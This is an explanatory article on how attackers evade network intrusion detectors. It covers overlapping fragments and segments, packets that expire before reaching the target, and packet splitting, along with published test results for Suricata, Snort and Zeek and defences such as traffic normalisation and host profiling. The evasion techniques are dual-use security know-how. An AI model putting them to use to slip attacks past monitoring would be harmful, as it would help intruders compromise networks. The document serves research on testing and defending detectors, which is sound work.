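# Packet-level evasion of intrusion detectors as a threat model for testing learned detectors

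## How a network intrusion detector reads traffic

An intrusion detector is a program or device that watches a computer or network for signs of attack and raises an alert when it finds them. Host-based detectors run on the machine they protect and read its logs, while network detectors read the traffic between machines. In 1998, security researchers showed that an attacker can arrange traffic so that a network detector and the machine behind it extract different messages from the same packets, and they classified the ways to do this. Most detectors at the time searched for known attack patterns. Many newer ones instead use a statistical model fitted to recorded traffic. Research on the robustness of these models is a separate literature with its own vocabulary, and researchers in it disagree about what a fair test should alter.

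### Packets, fragments and segments

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets. A packet has a header, which holds addresses, lengths and control fields, and a payload, which is the data it carries. The outermost rules are those of the Internet Protocol (IP), which Postel (1981) specified in *Internet Protocol*. IP handles each packet independently and does not acknowledge packets or resend lost ones. A checksum lets a receiver discard a packet whose header contains errors. To stop packets from circulating forever, the sender sets a time-to-live field, which machines along the route reduce. They discard the packet if the value reaches zero before it arrives.

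Links differ in the largest packet they can carry. When a packet is too big for the next link, a router can split it into smaller packets called fragments, which the destination puts back together. In each fragment's header, an identification number shows which fragments belong together, an offset gives the fragment's position in the original data (in units of eight bytes), and a flag shows whether more fragments follow. Suppose a packet with 3,000 bytes of data has to cross a link that takes packets of at most 1,500 bytes, including a 20-byte header. The router makes three fragments, carrying 1,480, 1,480 and 40 bytes at offsets 0, 185 and 370, and sets the flag on the first two.

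Most applications need more than IP offers, so they run on top of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). In the current standard, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, Eddy describes what applications get as a "reliable, in-order, byte-stream service". The sender splits the stream into segments and sends each one inside an IP packet. Every byte has a sequence number. A 500-byte segment that starts at number 1001 covers bytes 1001 to 1500, and the receiver acknowledges it by sending 1501, the number of the next byte it expects. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender transmits the data again, and the receiver uses the sequence numbers to recognise duplicates.

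The receiver also announces a window, the range of sequence numbers it will currently accept. A segment is in the window if either its first or its last byte falls inside, so a segment containing both old and new data is acceptable. Receivers allow this because networks lose and repeat data, but it means that two segments can legitimately cover some of the same bytes. Fragments can also overlap, depending on their offsets and lengths.

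Reassembly means putting fragments or segments back together into the original data. The destination has to do this, and a detector must do it separately and get the same result to read the same data.

### A copy of the traffic

A network intrusion detector is usually a passive monitor. Its network interface picks up every packet on the link, whatever the destination address, and the detector analyzes copies while the originals continue to the machine they were meant for, called the target host. The effect of the traffic depends on how the target host interprets it. Installing a passive monitor doesn't slow the network or require changes to the machines on it. However, if the monitor crashes, traffic continues to flow and attacks pass unobserved.

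A deeper problem is that a copy of a packet contains too little information to predict how the target host will behave after receiving it, as *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) explains at length. Operating systems handle some packets differently. Most discard a packet with a bad checksum in UDP (a simpler alternative to TCP), but some older ones might accept it. Location and timing also matter, since the monitor may sit several hops from the target and handle the packet earlier, and the packet can expire after passing the monitor but before reaching the target. The host's condition can also change. A host that has run out of memory drops incoming packets, and the monitor can't detect this from the packet even if it has a perfect model of the host's operating system.

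The monitor also copies the target's replies, which help a little in working out what data the target accepted. A TCP acknowledgement shows that the target has received everything up to a certain sequence number, but not what those bytes contained. If two different versions of byte 1200 went past, an acknowledgement of 1501 doesn't reveal which one the target kept.

### From packets to an alert

A detector works in up to four steps. Capture obtains copies of the packets. Reassembly restores the data stream from fragments and segments. Feature extraction turns packets or streams into input for the decision rule. For most learned detectors, this input is a list of numbers. The last step is the decision whether to raise an alert.

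A signature detector, the kind that dominated the market in 1998, matches traffic against patterns that people wrote in advance. Ptacek and Newsham's example is a detector that guards web servers by looking for the string "phf", the name of a vulnerable program, inside a request for a page. Some signatures need only a single packet, such as a suspicious fragment offset, which is visible in the header. But a string can be split across two segments so that neither contains all of it, and then only a detector that reassembles the stream will find it. A detector that searches for strings therefore depends heavily on reassembly. Its feature extraction consists only of parsing the protocol and picking out the relevant field, and it makes its decision by comparing strings.

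A learned detector uses a decision rule fitted to data, sometimes labelled examples of attacks and normal traffic, and sometimes normal traffic alone. A detector trained only on normal traffic flags whatever departs from it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, describe the general pipeline of such systems as capture, feature engineering and classification. Reassembly is not a separate stage in that description, and whether it happens at all depends on what input the model takes.

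**Flow statistics.** A flow is the packets of one conversation between two endpoints, and many learned detectors receive only a summary of it. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes how a metering system turns a stream of packets into flow records, and notes that the designer trades fidelity of measurement against scale. *Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a detector for centrally programmed networks that keeps only the duration, packet count and byte count of each flow. It drops the other fields because they were often empty or added nothing to the learning. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) extracts 30 features, including packet counts in each direction, the largest, smallest and average packet lengths, bytes per second, the gaps between packets, and the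 periods in which a connection was active or idle.

These numbers can be computed without knowing the content of the traffic. A flow-fed detector therefore uses capture, feature extraction and decision, and can skip TCP stream reassembly. IP fragments complicate this slightly. The port numbers that help distinguish conversations are at the start of the original packet's data, so later fragments lack them, and a meter that groups packets by port needs a rule for assigning those fragments.

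**Running per-packet statistics.** A flow record is complete only when the flow ends or the meter closes it. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) instead describes a detector that works packet by packet. A parser reads each packet's arrival time, size and network addresses, and a feature extractor updates running statistics about the sender and about the traffic between sender and receiver. For each stream of values, such as packet sizes, the extractor stores a weight $w$, a sum $LS$ and a sum of squares $SS$. The mean is $LS/w$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{|SS/w-(LS/w)^2|}$. Before each update, the extractor multiplies the stored values by $2^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the time since the last packet in that stream, so that older traffic counts for less. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight of old traffic halves every second. The extractor computes 23 statistics at each of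 five decay rates, which correspond to windows from about 100 milliseconds to a minute, for a total of 115 numbers per packet.

Kitsune makes its decision using a group of autoencoders, small neural networks trained to reproduce their input. Each handles a subset of the 115 numbers. Because they train on normal traffic, they reproduce normal patterns well and unusual ones badly. A final autoencoder combines their errors into one score. Kitsune stores the largest score from training, $\phi$, and raises an alert when a later packet's score exceeds $\phi\beta$, where $\beta$ is a sensitivity setting of at least 1.

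Mirsky and colleagues list Kitsune's components as a packet capturer, a parser, a feature extractor, a feature mapper (which sorts the features into groups) and an anomaly detector. The lack of a reassembly component fits Kitsune's purpose, since they designed it to run on cheap routers and discard each packet as soon as it has processed it, and reassembly requires holding data until the missing pieces arrive.

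Some learned detectors look at the raw bytes of packet content. Mirsky and colleagues mention PAYL, an earlier system that models simple histograms of packet content, in effect how often each byte value appears. Such a detector extracts few or no features based on timings and counts. It can score each packet's payload alone, or it can reassemble the stream first and score that, in which case it has the same prediction problem as a signature detector.

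Detectors that take bytes as input seem to be less common, partly because of encryption. Han and colleagues found that most learned detectors were likely to ignore payloads, because inspecting them is resource-intensive and may be impossible when traffic is encrypted. Detectors without payload features suit a narrower range of attacks, mainly those that show up in volume or repetition, such as flooding, scanning, password guessing and botnet traffic. According to Han and colleagues, an attack that consists of one malicious database query in one ordinary-looking request is outside the scope of these detectors.

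### Counting errors

Two rates describe how well a detector performs. The detection rate, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Here $TP$ counts flagged attacks, $FN$ missed attacks, $FP$ flagged harmless items and $TN$ harmless items not flagged. Neither rate means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Raising $\beta$ in Kitsune can only reduce the number of alerts, so it lowers false alarms at the risk of missing more attacks.

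Because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alerts false. On a day with a million harmless flows and 100 attacks, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate produces 95 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. The rates also depend on the unit being counted. Kitsune scores packets, while a flow-fed detector scores flows. Detecting 95% of attack packets is not equivalent to detecting 95% of attack flows, because a single alert may be enough to expose an attack made up of thousands of packets.

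### Threat models and two meanings of "evasion"

A detection rate measured on recorded attacks is weak evidence of how a detector will perform against an attacker who adapts to it. To test that, a tester needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, available actions and the resources those actions require. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems along roughly these lines. Goals include making the system unavailable, making it give wrong answers and extracting private information. Capabilities include control over training data, control over the inputs to a finished model, and permission to query it. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most query it. Gray-box cases fall in between.

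In Han and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants malicious traffic to pass as harmless, can alter only traffic from devices under its control, and gets no output from the detector's classifier. In the gray-box version the attacker knows which features the detector uses, and in the black-box version the attacker has to guess. The model also limits how much extra traffic or delay the attacker will tolerate. Without that limit, the same detector may look much weaker, which is a reason to read the threat model before the results.

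The word "evasion" causes confusion because the two literatures use it differently. Ptacek and Newsham use it for a specific failure, in which the target host accepts data that the detector rejects or misses. (They call the reverse, in which the detector accepts data that the target doesn't, insertion.) NIST uses it for any modification of a deployed model's input that changes the model's prediction, such as altering a few pixels in a photograph. This definition doesn't require two machines to interpret the same data differently. Han and colleagues use the word both ways in one paper, for the older attacks on traditional detectors and for their own attack on learned ones.

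From here on, "evasion" has only the narrow, packet-level meaning, and "test-time attack" means any change to an input that is meant to make a trained classifier err. An evasion aimed at a learned detector is also a test-time attack, but slowing down a connection until its timings look normal is a test-time attack without evasion, because the detector and the target still interpret the data the same way.

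The taxonomy of insertion and evasion was built for signature detectors, and the question is whether it is also a sound test plan for learned detectors, and for which of them. Han and colleagues regard the older attacks as useful only against signature detectors that have no learning model. They have a point about a detector that reads only three numbers per flow, since it doesn't search for strings that an attacker could hide. But splitting the same data into more packets changes the counts, sizes and timings that such a detector reads, and a detector that reads bytes may have almost the same problem that signature detectors had in 1998. The taxonomy also covers changes to real packets that a real host must still accept, which machine-learning researchers call the problem space, whereas many robustness tests alter only the numbers computed from packets.

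## Insertion and evasion: when detector and target read the same packets differently

### The argument from missing information

Ptacek and Newsham found bugs in four products and argued that some errors would remain after any amount of debugging. Later work accepts most of that argument but revises one step.

Ptacek and Newsham's first premise, described earlier, is that a detector has to predict how the target host will treat a packet, which depends on facts about the host and the route to it. Their second is that a passive monitor gets information only from the packets it captures, which carry few of these facts. So some packet sequences have two readings that fit everything the monitor has captured, and the right one depends on something the monitor can't observe. Ptacek and Newsham call a problem ambiguous if the monitor can't settle an important question about a packet without a second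 source of information.

The premise about sources looks easiest to attack, because an administrator could give the detector a list of hosts and their operating systems. Ptacek and Newsham allow for this by noting what information would resolve each of the nine ambiguities they identify, a list they say isn't exhaustive. Six require knowing the target's operating system, two the layout of the network, and one the target's configuration. Their conclusion therefore applies only to a monitor without outside knowledge. Some of that knowledge, though, is hard to supply, such as a host's free memory at a given moment.

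They also separate ambiguities from plain mistakes. A detector that never verifies a packet's checksum accepts damaged packets that nearly every host discards. The vendor can fix that by adding the check, without a second source of information.

### Insertion, evasion and denial of service

Ptacek and Newsham illustrate insertion with an attacker who sends a word one letter per packet and adds an extra letter that only the detector accepts. The host reads "ATTACK" and the detector reads "ATXTACK", which doesn't match the detector's pattern.

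In the evasion example, the detector rejects a letter that the host accepts, so the host again reads "ATTACK" but the detector reads "ATTCK". Insertion and evasion both make the detector miss the attack, but they differ in which machine is stricter about what it accepts.

A vendor can reduce insertion by making the detector stricter, but an attacker can then use any packet that the detector rejects and some host still accepts for evasion. SessionWall-3, the strictest of the four products that Ptacek and Newsham tested, stopped recording a connection as soon as it captured a message closing that connection. This protected the product in several of their tests, but they pointed out that an attacker might be able to exploit the same strictness. They found the conditions for insertion more often than any other weakness, but considered evasion easier to exploit and more damaging, because a whole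 session can pass in packets that the detector discards.

In denial of service, their third class, the attacker targets the detector's availability by crashing it or using up its processor time, memory, disk space or network capacity. A detector is more exposed to this than the hosts behind it because it has to keep track of every host's conversations. Ptacek and Newsham call a passive detector fail-open because a crash doesn't stop the traffic. Some detectors block addresses in response to alerts, so an attacker can get them to cut off an important server by forging attacks that seem to come from it.

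Their tests compared each detector with a real host, which many later tests do not do. They took one known attack on web servers that all four products could recognise and sent it to the host in different packet arrangements. The host printed whatever its network software accepted, which showed what a correct detector should have reported. This let them catch both alerts about requests the host never accepted and failures to report requests it did accept.

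None of the four products detected the attack when it arrived in IP fragments. A separate check showed that one of them could reassemble fragments, but it didn't search for patterns in TCP streams that arrived in fragments. Ptacek and Newsham warned readers not to treat the number of failed tests as a score, since one bug could make a product fail a whole group of tests. They also had limited access to one product and couldn't run every test on it.

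### Three sources of ambiguity

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, sorted the openings for evasion by cause. The detector's analysis may be incomplete, as when it doesn't reassemble fragments, or reassembles them only if they arrive in order. The detector may lack information about how the target's software behaves, which varies because standards leave rare cases unspecified and operating systems implement different parts of the standards. Or it may lack information about the network path, so that it can't determine whether a packet will reach the target.

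A careful vendor can in principle fix incomplete analysis, but better programming can't fix the other two causes, because the missing facts are outside the detector. Handley and colleagues add that the attacker may be better informed than the defender, since the attacker can probe a host to learn how it behaves, perhaps without being noticed. Their scheme fits the 1998 list well. The list's plain mistakes are incomplete analysis, the ambiguities that require knowing an operating system or a configuration concern host behaviour, and the two that require knowing the network layout concern the path.

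Having a detector report such traffic simply for looking strange presents two difficulties. Ptacek and Newsham note that overlapping segments are uncommon, and they consider a connection made up entirely of them almost certainly an attack. But an administrator would learn from the alert only that something may be happening, not which attack it is. Handley and colleagues add that harmless traffic also contains a noticeable amount of very odd material, including repeated segments whose contents don't match, and this would set off the same alarm. The value of the defence depends heavily on how often that happens, though neither paper's argument relies on a precise rate.

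Researchers don't entirely agree on what counts as an ambiguity. In *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities*, Xue, Huremagic and colleagues (2025) surveyed 31 earlier works on evading devices that inspect traffic in transit, which both censors and security teams use. They sorted the methods by protocol layer and by whether the ambiguity lies within one packet or between several. They excluded packets that expire before they reach the target, because the rule for expiry leaves little room for interpretation. Handley and colleagues treat such packets as a central example of ambiguity.

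Both choices make sense, given what each group wanted to explain. Xue and colleagues wanted to tell products apart by their behaviour, and expiry doesn't help with that. But expiry matters to a detector's operator, because even if the detector and the target ran identical software, they would reconstruct different data from a connection in which some packets reached only one of them. The 1998 definitions cover both differences in how the two interpret a packet and differences in which packets they receive.

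Xue and colleagues also found evidence that differences in interpretation persist. They could reliably distinguish many inspection products from the outside with only 20 to 40 well-chosen test sequences, and the behaviour of the open-source products they followed changed very little over several years and major releases. They attribute the differences to shortcuts that vendors take for speed, gaps in the standards, and wording that developers interpret differently.

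### Data that is only partly accepted

Ptacek and Newsham's 1998 definitions treat a packet as something a machine either accepts or rejects. This works for a packet with a bad checksum, but not for two packets that cover some of the same bytes, because a host may keep half of one and all of the other. Ptacek and Newsham knew that hosts did this, and they listed how six operating systems handled overlapping IP fragments. Two always kept the older data, while four preferred the newer data in one kind of overlap.

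Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, redefined insertion and evasion to cover packets that are accepted only in part. They compare the data that each machine passes up to the next protocol layer after reassembly, regardless of which packets it accepted. In their example, one machine ends up with "ATTACK" and the other with "AT00CK". Both machines accepted part of each chunk (their word for a fragment or a segment), and the results differ only in the middle two bytes.

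The new definitions also distinguish the two terms by which machine is left with the malicious data, rather than by which machine accepted more. For Aubard and colleagues, evasion means that a malicious payload is visible in the host's data and absent from the detector's, and insertion means that it is visible in the detector's data and absent from the host's. The victim of an insertion is therefore the detector, which may raise false alarms that waste an analyst's time or process data that triggers a flaw in the detector itself. Under these definitions, the "ATXTACK" example from 1998 is an evasion, because the host received the attack and the detector didn't find it. The older definitions apply here except in discussion of Aubard and colleagues' results.

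They also asked how many kinds of overlap there are. Each chunk covers an interval of byte positions, and two intervals can stand in 13 relations, according to James Allen's 1983 scheme for reasoning about time. In four of these the chunks don't overlap, because they either touch or leave a gap, in either order. That leaves $3 \times 3 = 9$ kinds of overlap, since the newer chunk can start before, with or after the older one, and can end before, with or after it.

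| | Newer chunk ends first | Both end together | Newer chunk ends last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newer chunk starts first** | It covers the beginning of the older chunk | It contains the older chunk and shares its end | It extends past the older chunk on both sides |
| **Both start together** | It lies within the older chunk and shares its start | It covers exactly the same bytes | It contains the older chunk and shares its start |
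| **Newer chunk starts last** | It lies inside the older chunk | It lies within the older chunk and shares its end | It covers the end of the older chunk |

Testers can use the list to tell when they have finished, at least for pairs. Aubard and colleagues translated earlier studies into the same nine relations and found that most had tested only some of the relations or hadn't reported which ones they tested. The original 1998 study had covered two of the nine.

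### Three detectors and four families of hosts

Aubard and colleagues then tested three widely used detectors, Suricata, Snort and Zeek, against four operating system families: Windows, Linux, Solaris, and the BSD systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD, which behaved identically to each other. They put a distinct marker in each chunk to show which chunk's data had survived. The hosts echoed back what they had reassembled, and the detectors raised an alert for each marker they found. A case counted as inconsistent if the detector and the host ended up with different data.

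| | Suricata | Snort | Zeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | 8 of 36 (22%) | 4 of 36 (11%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| IPv6 | 9 of 36 (25%) | 6 of 36 (17%) | 28 of 36 (78%) |
| TCP | 1 of 36 (3%) | 1 of 36 (3%) | 11 of 36 (31%) |

Each entry covers 36 cases, one for each combination of nine relations and four families. IPv4 and IPv6 are the older and newer versions of the Internet Protocol. Suricata and Snort let an administrator choose a reassembly policy for each host, and the comparison assumes the administrator has chosen the right one. Zeek has no such setting, and for TCP it always keeps the oldest data, as Windows does. It agreed with Windows in all nine TCP cases, so its 11 disagreements all came from the other three families. Like Suricata and Snort, Zeek can instead raise an alert about overlaps.

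These percentages are shares of test cases, not rates of missed attacks. Each case counts equally, however rare the overlap is in practice, and Aubard and colleagues knew of no systematic study of how often overlaps with conflicting data occur in real traffic. But an attacker needs only one inconsistent case, so even 3% isn't necessarily safe. The consequences of a disagreement also vary. Suricata disagreed with hosts in a quarter of the IPv6 cases, but none of those disagreements allowed an evasion in the 2025 sense. The hosts had discarded data that Suricata kept, which could cause a false alarm but not hide an attack. With Zeek, the IPv6 disagreements allowed evasion against all four families.

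The low TCP figures for Suricata and Snort are explained by the history of their host policies, which both detectors take from two studies of operating systems, by Novak in 2005 and by Novak and Sturges in 2007. TCP behaviour has barely changed since then, except in Linux. But Windows and Linux have both changed how they handle overlapping IPv4 fragments, so a detector that copied the 2005 findings perfectly would now get that handling wrong. Outdated findings do not explain every error, however. Suricata's IPv4 behaviour differed from that of the BSD systems, even though those systems still followed the policy Suricata was meant to copy.

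A clearer standard doesn't guarantee that systems will handle overlaps consistently. The IPv4 and TCP standards don't prescribe how to resolve overlaps, whereas the IPv6 standard has banned overlapping fragments since 2017. In *Lost in Reassembly*, Oprea (2025) tried 720 overlapping sequences of IPv6 fragments on several operating systems and found inconsistent policies there too. Every system still reassembled some of the sequences. Suricata's alerts in those experiments didn't always match the payload that the host received, so even an alert doesn't show that the detector has read the traffic correctly.

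The results also depend on what surrounds an overlap. The figures in the table come from tests of one overlap at a time. When Aubard and colleagues put all nine into a single IPv4 sequence, Windows and Linux treated six of them differently than in the separate tests, and the other systems treated three differently. A host may therefore not have a fixed rule for each relation.

### Three chunks instead of two

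That suspicion led to a second paper by much of the same group, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025), on sequences of three chunks. Three chunks form three pairs, and each pair can stand in any of the 13 relations, so there are 2,197 combinations. Most are impossible because their relations contradict each other. For example, A can't be before B, B before C and C before A. The researchers found 409 that can occur. They ran these with various extra chunks before and after, for a total of 10,362 test cases for each version of IP and 4,642 for TCP.

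Among the 18 to 23 implementations tested for each protocol, there were 15 different behaviours for IPv4 and 14 each for IPv6 and TCP. Earlier studies had described five or six. Five of the six operating system families had changed at least one policy within ten years, sometimes drastically. Two successive versions of Debian Linux reassembled only 44% of the IPv4 cases in the same way.

The more troubling result for detectors was that a host's behaviour with two chunks often did not predict its behaviour with three. The researchers tried several methods of deriving the three-chunk behaviour from the two-chunk behaviour, and succeeded for only 25 of the 61 implementations, counting each protocol separately. Suricata and Snort apply rules for pairs to sequences of any length. So although the nine relations cover every way two chunks can overlap, a detector that handles all nine correctly can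 still misread a longer sequence.

This study used the detectors' default policies, on the grounds that configuring a policy for every host is too costly for most organisations. With these defaults, Snort's IPv4 disagreement with recent Debian systems reached 66%, against 11% across all four families in the earlier test. The test cases also differed, so the gap isn't purely an effect of configuration.

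### Disagreement above the transport layer

*Evasion Techniques* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2012) surveyed five methods of getting attacks past signature detectors and tried them on three then-recent products. Two of the methods work at the level of packets. Packet splitting divides data into small pieces that don't overlap, and duplicate insertion adds pieces that repeat or overlap others. The survey found that duplicate insertion had become less effective, but that splitting could still work because a detector on a busy network may not have the memory to reassemble everything. The finding about duplicate insertion is compatible with the 2025 results for TCP, where Suricata and Snort did well if configured correctly, but it fits less well with the IP results.

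The other three methods are denial of service, payload mutation and shellcode mutation. Payload mutation rewrites a request in an equivalent form, for instance by replacing letters in a web address with their numeric codes. This can cause a mismatch much like those between packet readers, because server programs differ in the forms they accept. Shellcode mutation rewrites the attacker's program so that it does the same thing with different instructions. The detector and the host may read every byte the same way, and the detector fails only because its pattern describes another version of the program. Cheng and colleagues call all five methods evasion, a broader meaning than the word has here.

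Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Intention to Practice*, looked for disagreements at this higher level. They gave Snort 3, Suricata and the older Snort 2 the same 4,661 detection rules, which covered the application protocols for web pages, file transfer, domain names and internet calls. They used the rules to generate messages that should trigger them, along with altered, repeated and combined versions. They then sent the same messages to all three detectors and treated any difference in alerts as a possible problem.

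The researchers reported 10,873 unique problems, counting each rule or combination of rules that went wrong. More than half came from messages that combined two rules. They sorted the problems by cause into 18 categories. After examining the problems by hand, they rated 65.7% as severe, meaning that a malicious message built to exploit the problem produced no alert. Another 21.2% led to false or partly missing alerts, and 13.1% involved messages that wouldn't work on a real host.

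Only some of these problems are the kind of misreading that Ptacek and Newsham described. About 23% were errors in parsing protocols. In one category of these errors, Snort 3 skipped web responses with a particular malformed field, although ordinary web clients accepted them, which is an evasion in the strict sense. The largest category, at 29.8%, arose because each detector stops inspecting packets above a certain size. Suricata's difficulties with complicated search patterns were the next largest, at 21.1%. Handley and colleagues would call these incomplete analysis, since handling them correctly requires no further facts about the host. A further 10.9% were alerts that Suricata failed to raise under heavy load, which is closer to denial of service. About 5% were faults in the rules themselves.

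The method finds errors by comparing detectors with one another. When two disagree about a message, at least one is probably wrong, but the method can miss an error that all three share. It exposed the size limits because they differed slightly between products, and would probably have missed them if they had been identical. Ptacek and Newsham's arrangement, with a real host as the reference, doesn't have this weakness, but it would have been slow to run for thousands of rules. Liu and colleagues got some of the same benefit by checking afterwards, by hand, whether messages would work at the receiving end.

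Testing with recorded traffic would have revealed very little of this. When Liu and colleagues replayed two public collections of attack traffic, from 2017 and 2018, each collection triggered less than 3% of the rules in each of the three detectors, while the team's generated messages triggered more than 90%.

### A relation between two readers

Let $p$ be a sequence of packets, $T(p)$ the data that the target host reconstructs from it, and $D(p)$ the data that the detector reconstructs. Insertion and evasion are ways for $D(p)$ and $T(p)$ to differ. Neither definition refers to an unaltered version of $p$ or to the size of any change from it.

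A robustness test in machine learning usually changes an input $x$ to $x'$, keeping the distance $\lVert x' - x \rVert$ below some limit, and checks whether a classifier gives a different answer. Unlike a test for insertion or evasion, it doesn't compare how two systems interpret the same input.

The size of a change to the packets doesn't determine whether the detector and the target read different data. An attacker who sends the same data in ten times as many packets changes the packet count greatly, but if both machines reassemble correctly, they still read the same bytes. But a single conflicting bit in an overlap can make them read different data. This matters because detectors often identify a known malicious file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from all of its contents, and Aubard and colleagues point out that one wrong bit gives the wrong hash.

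No packet alteration always moves a sequence towards evasion, because the outcome depends on both the detector and the target host. Xue and colleagues cite measurements in which at least 86.74% of the methods that worked against one inspection device failed against another. The target matters just as much, since the same overlap can hide data from a detector in front of a BSD server but not in front of a Linux server. A report that a detector missed an attack in overlapping packets is incomplete unless it identifies the host, because if the host also discarded those packets, no attack took place.

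## Normalisation and other defences against ambiguous packets

Normalisation is a defence, although lists of evasion techniques often include it alongside insertion and fragmentation. A normaliser sits in the traffic path and rewrites or drops ambiguous packets, so that the packets it forwards can be read in only one way. Handley and colleagues described one in *Network Intrusion Detection* in 2001. Other researchers developed a similar device, the protocol scrubber, at about the same time. Here, normalisation always refers to packets, not to the machine-learning practice of rescaling features to a common range.

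### How the 2001 normaliser works

When two TCP segments carry different data for the same positions in the stream, a passive detector has to predict which version the target host will keep. A normaliser makes this prediction unnecessary by resolving the conflict before the packets reach the detector or the host. It keeps a copy of the first version and writes it over the conflicting data in the second segment before forwarding that segment. The detector and the host then receive the same bytes, whether the host keeps old data or new.

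In the notation used earlier, the normaliser replaces the packet sequence $p$ with $N(p)$ so that $D(N(p)) = T(N(p))$ for any detector and host that handle unambiguous traffic correctly. The normaliser's rule for resolving ambiguities can differ from the host's, as long as the normaliser applies it every time.

The normaliser also discards packets with bad checksums, so the detector doesn't have to verify checksums itself. If a TCP option that is legal only in the packets that open a connection appears later, the normaliser deletes it, because some hosts might still honour it. It reassembles IP fragments and forwards the resulting packet, splitting it again if necessary. If a packet might expire between the detector and the target, the normaliser can raise its time-to-live so that it arrives. Handley and colleagues found more than 70 such rules by going through the protocol headers field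 by field.

Handley and colleagues describe a TCP ambiguity that normalisation can't resolve. Their rules also stop at IP and TCP, so a malformed web response like those Liu and colleagues used against Snort 3 would pass through unchanged.

### Speed, memory and side effects

Handley and colleagues built a prototype called norm and timed it on a PC that cost less than $1,000. The program read recorded packets from one area of memory, normalised them and wrote them to another, so the timings exclude the time needed to move packets on and off the network.

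| Test | Packets per second | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying TCP traffic without examining it | 727,270 | 2,856 Mb/s |
| Normalising the same traffic | 101,000 | 397 Mb/s |
| Normalising it with every TCP packet duplicated | 60,220 | 236 Mb/s |
| Normalising small fragments, slightly out of order | 299,670 fragments | 86 Mb/s |
| Normalising small fragments, badly out of order | 144,870 fragments | 41 Mb/s |

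They concluded from the figure of about 100,000 packets per second that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a 100 Mb/s link in both directions. The absolute speeds are those of a 2001 computer, but the ratios between them will probably stay accurate for longer. They show that the traffic that takes longer to process is the kind an attacker would choose to send. Duplicated packets take longer because the normaliser has to compare each copy with the original, and badly ordered fragments do because it has to hold many unfinished packets at once, 335 in the worst test compared with 70 in the mildest.

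An attacker can try to fill the normaliser's memory by endlessly sending the first halves of packets and never the second halves. The normaliser therefore caps the memory for fragments and discards the oldest ones. When under attack, it aims to keep records only for TCP connections in which a machine inside the network has taken part, since an outsider can't easily fake those. If memory still runs short, it drops connections that don't seem to be making progress.

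This is possible because the normaliser is in the path and, unlike a passive detector, can refuse to forward traffic when it is overloaded. The drawback, according to the section *Normalization Tradeoffs* of the 2001 paper, is that an attacker may be able to make the normaliser cut off legitimate connections. An attack on its processor is less serious, since it delays packets without letting an ambiguity past. Restarting is another weakness, because the normaliser loses its records of the connections in progress. Operators of current detectors face a similar choice about overload. In Suricata, they can set a policy for what happens to a packet or a whole flow when the memory for reassembly runs out, according to *exception-policies.rst* in Debian's copy of the documentation.

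Normalisation also changes how the network behaves for legitimate users. Two copies of a fragment with different contents can't both be right, so dropping one does no further harm. But a low time-to-live is legal, and raising it breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by sending packets that expire along the way. Handley and colleagues left such decisions to each site, but warned that people tend to undervalue the protocols' original behaviour and give it up for short-term convenience.

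The normaliser sits between the outside world and the detector, so it cleans incoming traffic before the detector receives it. But traffic from an attacker inside the network reaches the detector first, with its ambiguities intact. A site concerned about inside attackers needs a second normaliser on the other side of the detector, or a detector built into the normaliser.

*Improving Network Intrusion Detection Classifiers by Non-payload-Based Exploit-Independent Obfuscations* (2018), a paper on learned detectors, lists reduced throughput and differences between platforms as problems with normalisation. Platform differences seem to be a minor problem for conflicting data, because the normaliser can apply any consistent rule. They are a more serious problem for legal but unusual packets, which some hosts may have good reason to accept.

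It is also hard to test whether a normaliser works, because most of the rules apply only to unusual or "impossible" traffic, according to *Evaluation methodology*, another section of the 2001 paper. The team fed recorded packets to norm and inspected the output. In one recording of TCP traffic, norm made 112,308 changes, but only 757 were to TCP itself. Most of the rest were routine edits to IP headers, such as resetting the time-to-live. A normaliser could therefore pass a test on ordinary traffic even if the test barely used most of its TCP rules.

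### Giving the detector the missing information

The main alternatives leave the traffic unchanged and try to supply the information a passive monitor lacks about how hosts read packets. One is to run a detector on every host, where the operating system has already settled how to read each packet. Handley and colleagues set this aside because it gives up the main advantage of network detection, that a few monitors can cover a whole site cheaply.

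Another defence is to follow every possible reading at once. This works if there are only a few, as when it is unclear which of two keys deletes a character at a login prompt. It fails when each new packet can add an ambiguity. In an example from the section *Other approaches*, eight packets carry two versions of each letter in a four-letter word, which allows $2^4 = 16$ readings. Twenty such letters would allow more than a million.

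The remaining defence is to learn about the hosts. In 2003, Umesh Shankar and Vern Paxson published a method called active mapping, which records in advance how each host treats ambiguous packets and where it sits in the network. The detector then looks up the profile of the host each packet is addressed to. This adds little work while the detector is running and doesn't break tools such as traceroute. But the profiles go out of date as machines come and go, as Paxson (2007) pointed out in *Preventing layer 3/4 evasions*.

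Snort adopted the idea quickly. In October 2004, its creator announced an experimental component that reassembled fragments as the target host would, and thanked Shankar and Paxson for the framework (Roesch, 2004, *Frag3 in CVS HEAD*). Suricata later offered the same kind of host-specific reassembly. This method requires an accurate list of each host's operating system and an accurate description of how each system reassembles data. It also assumes that the operating system determines the result.

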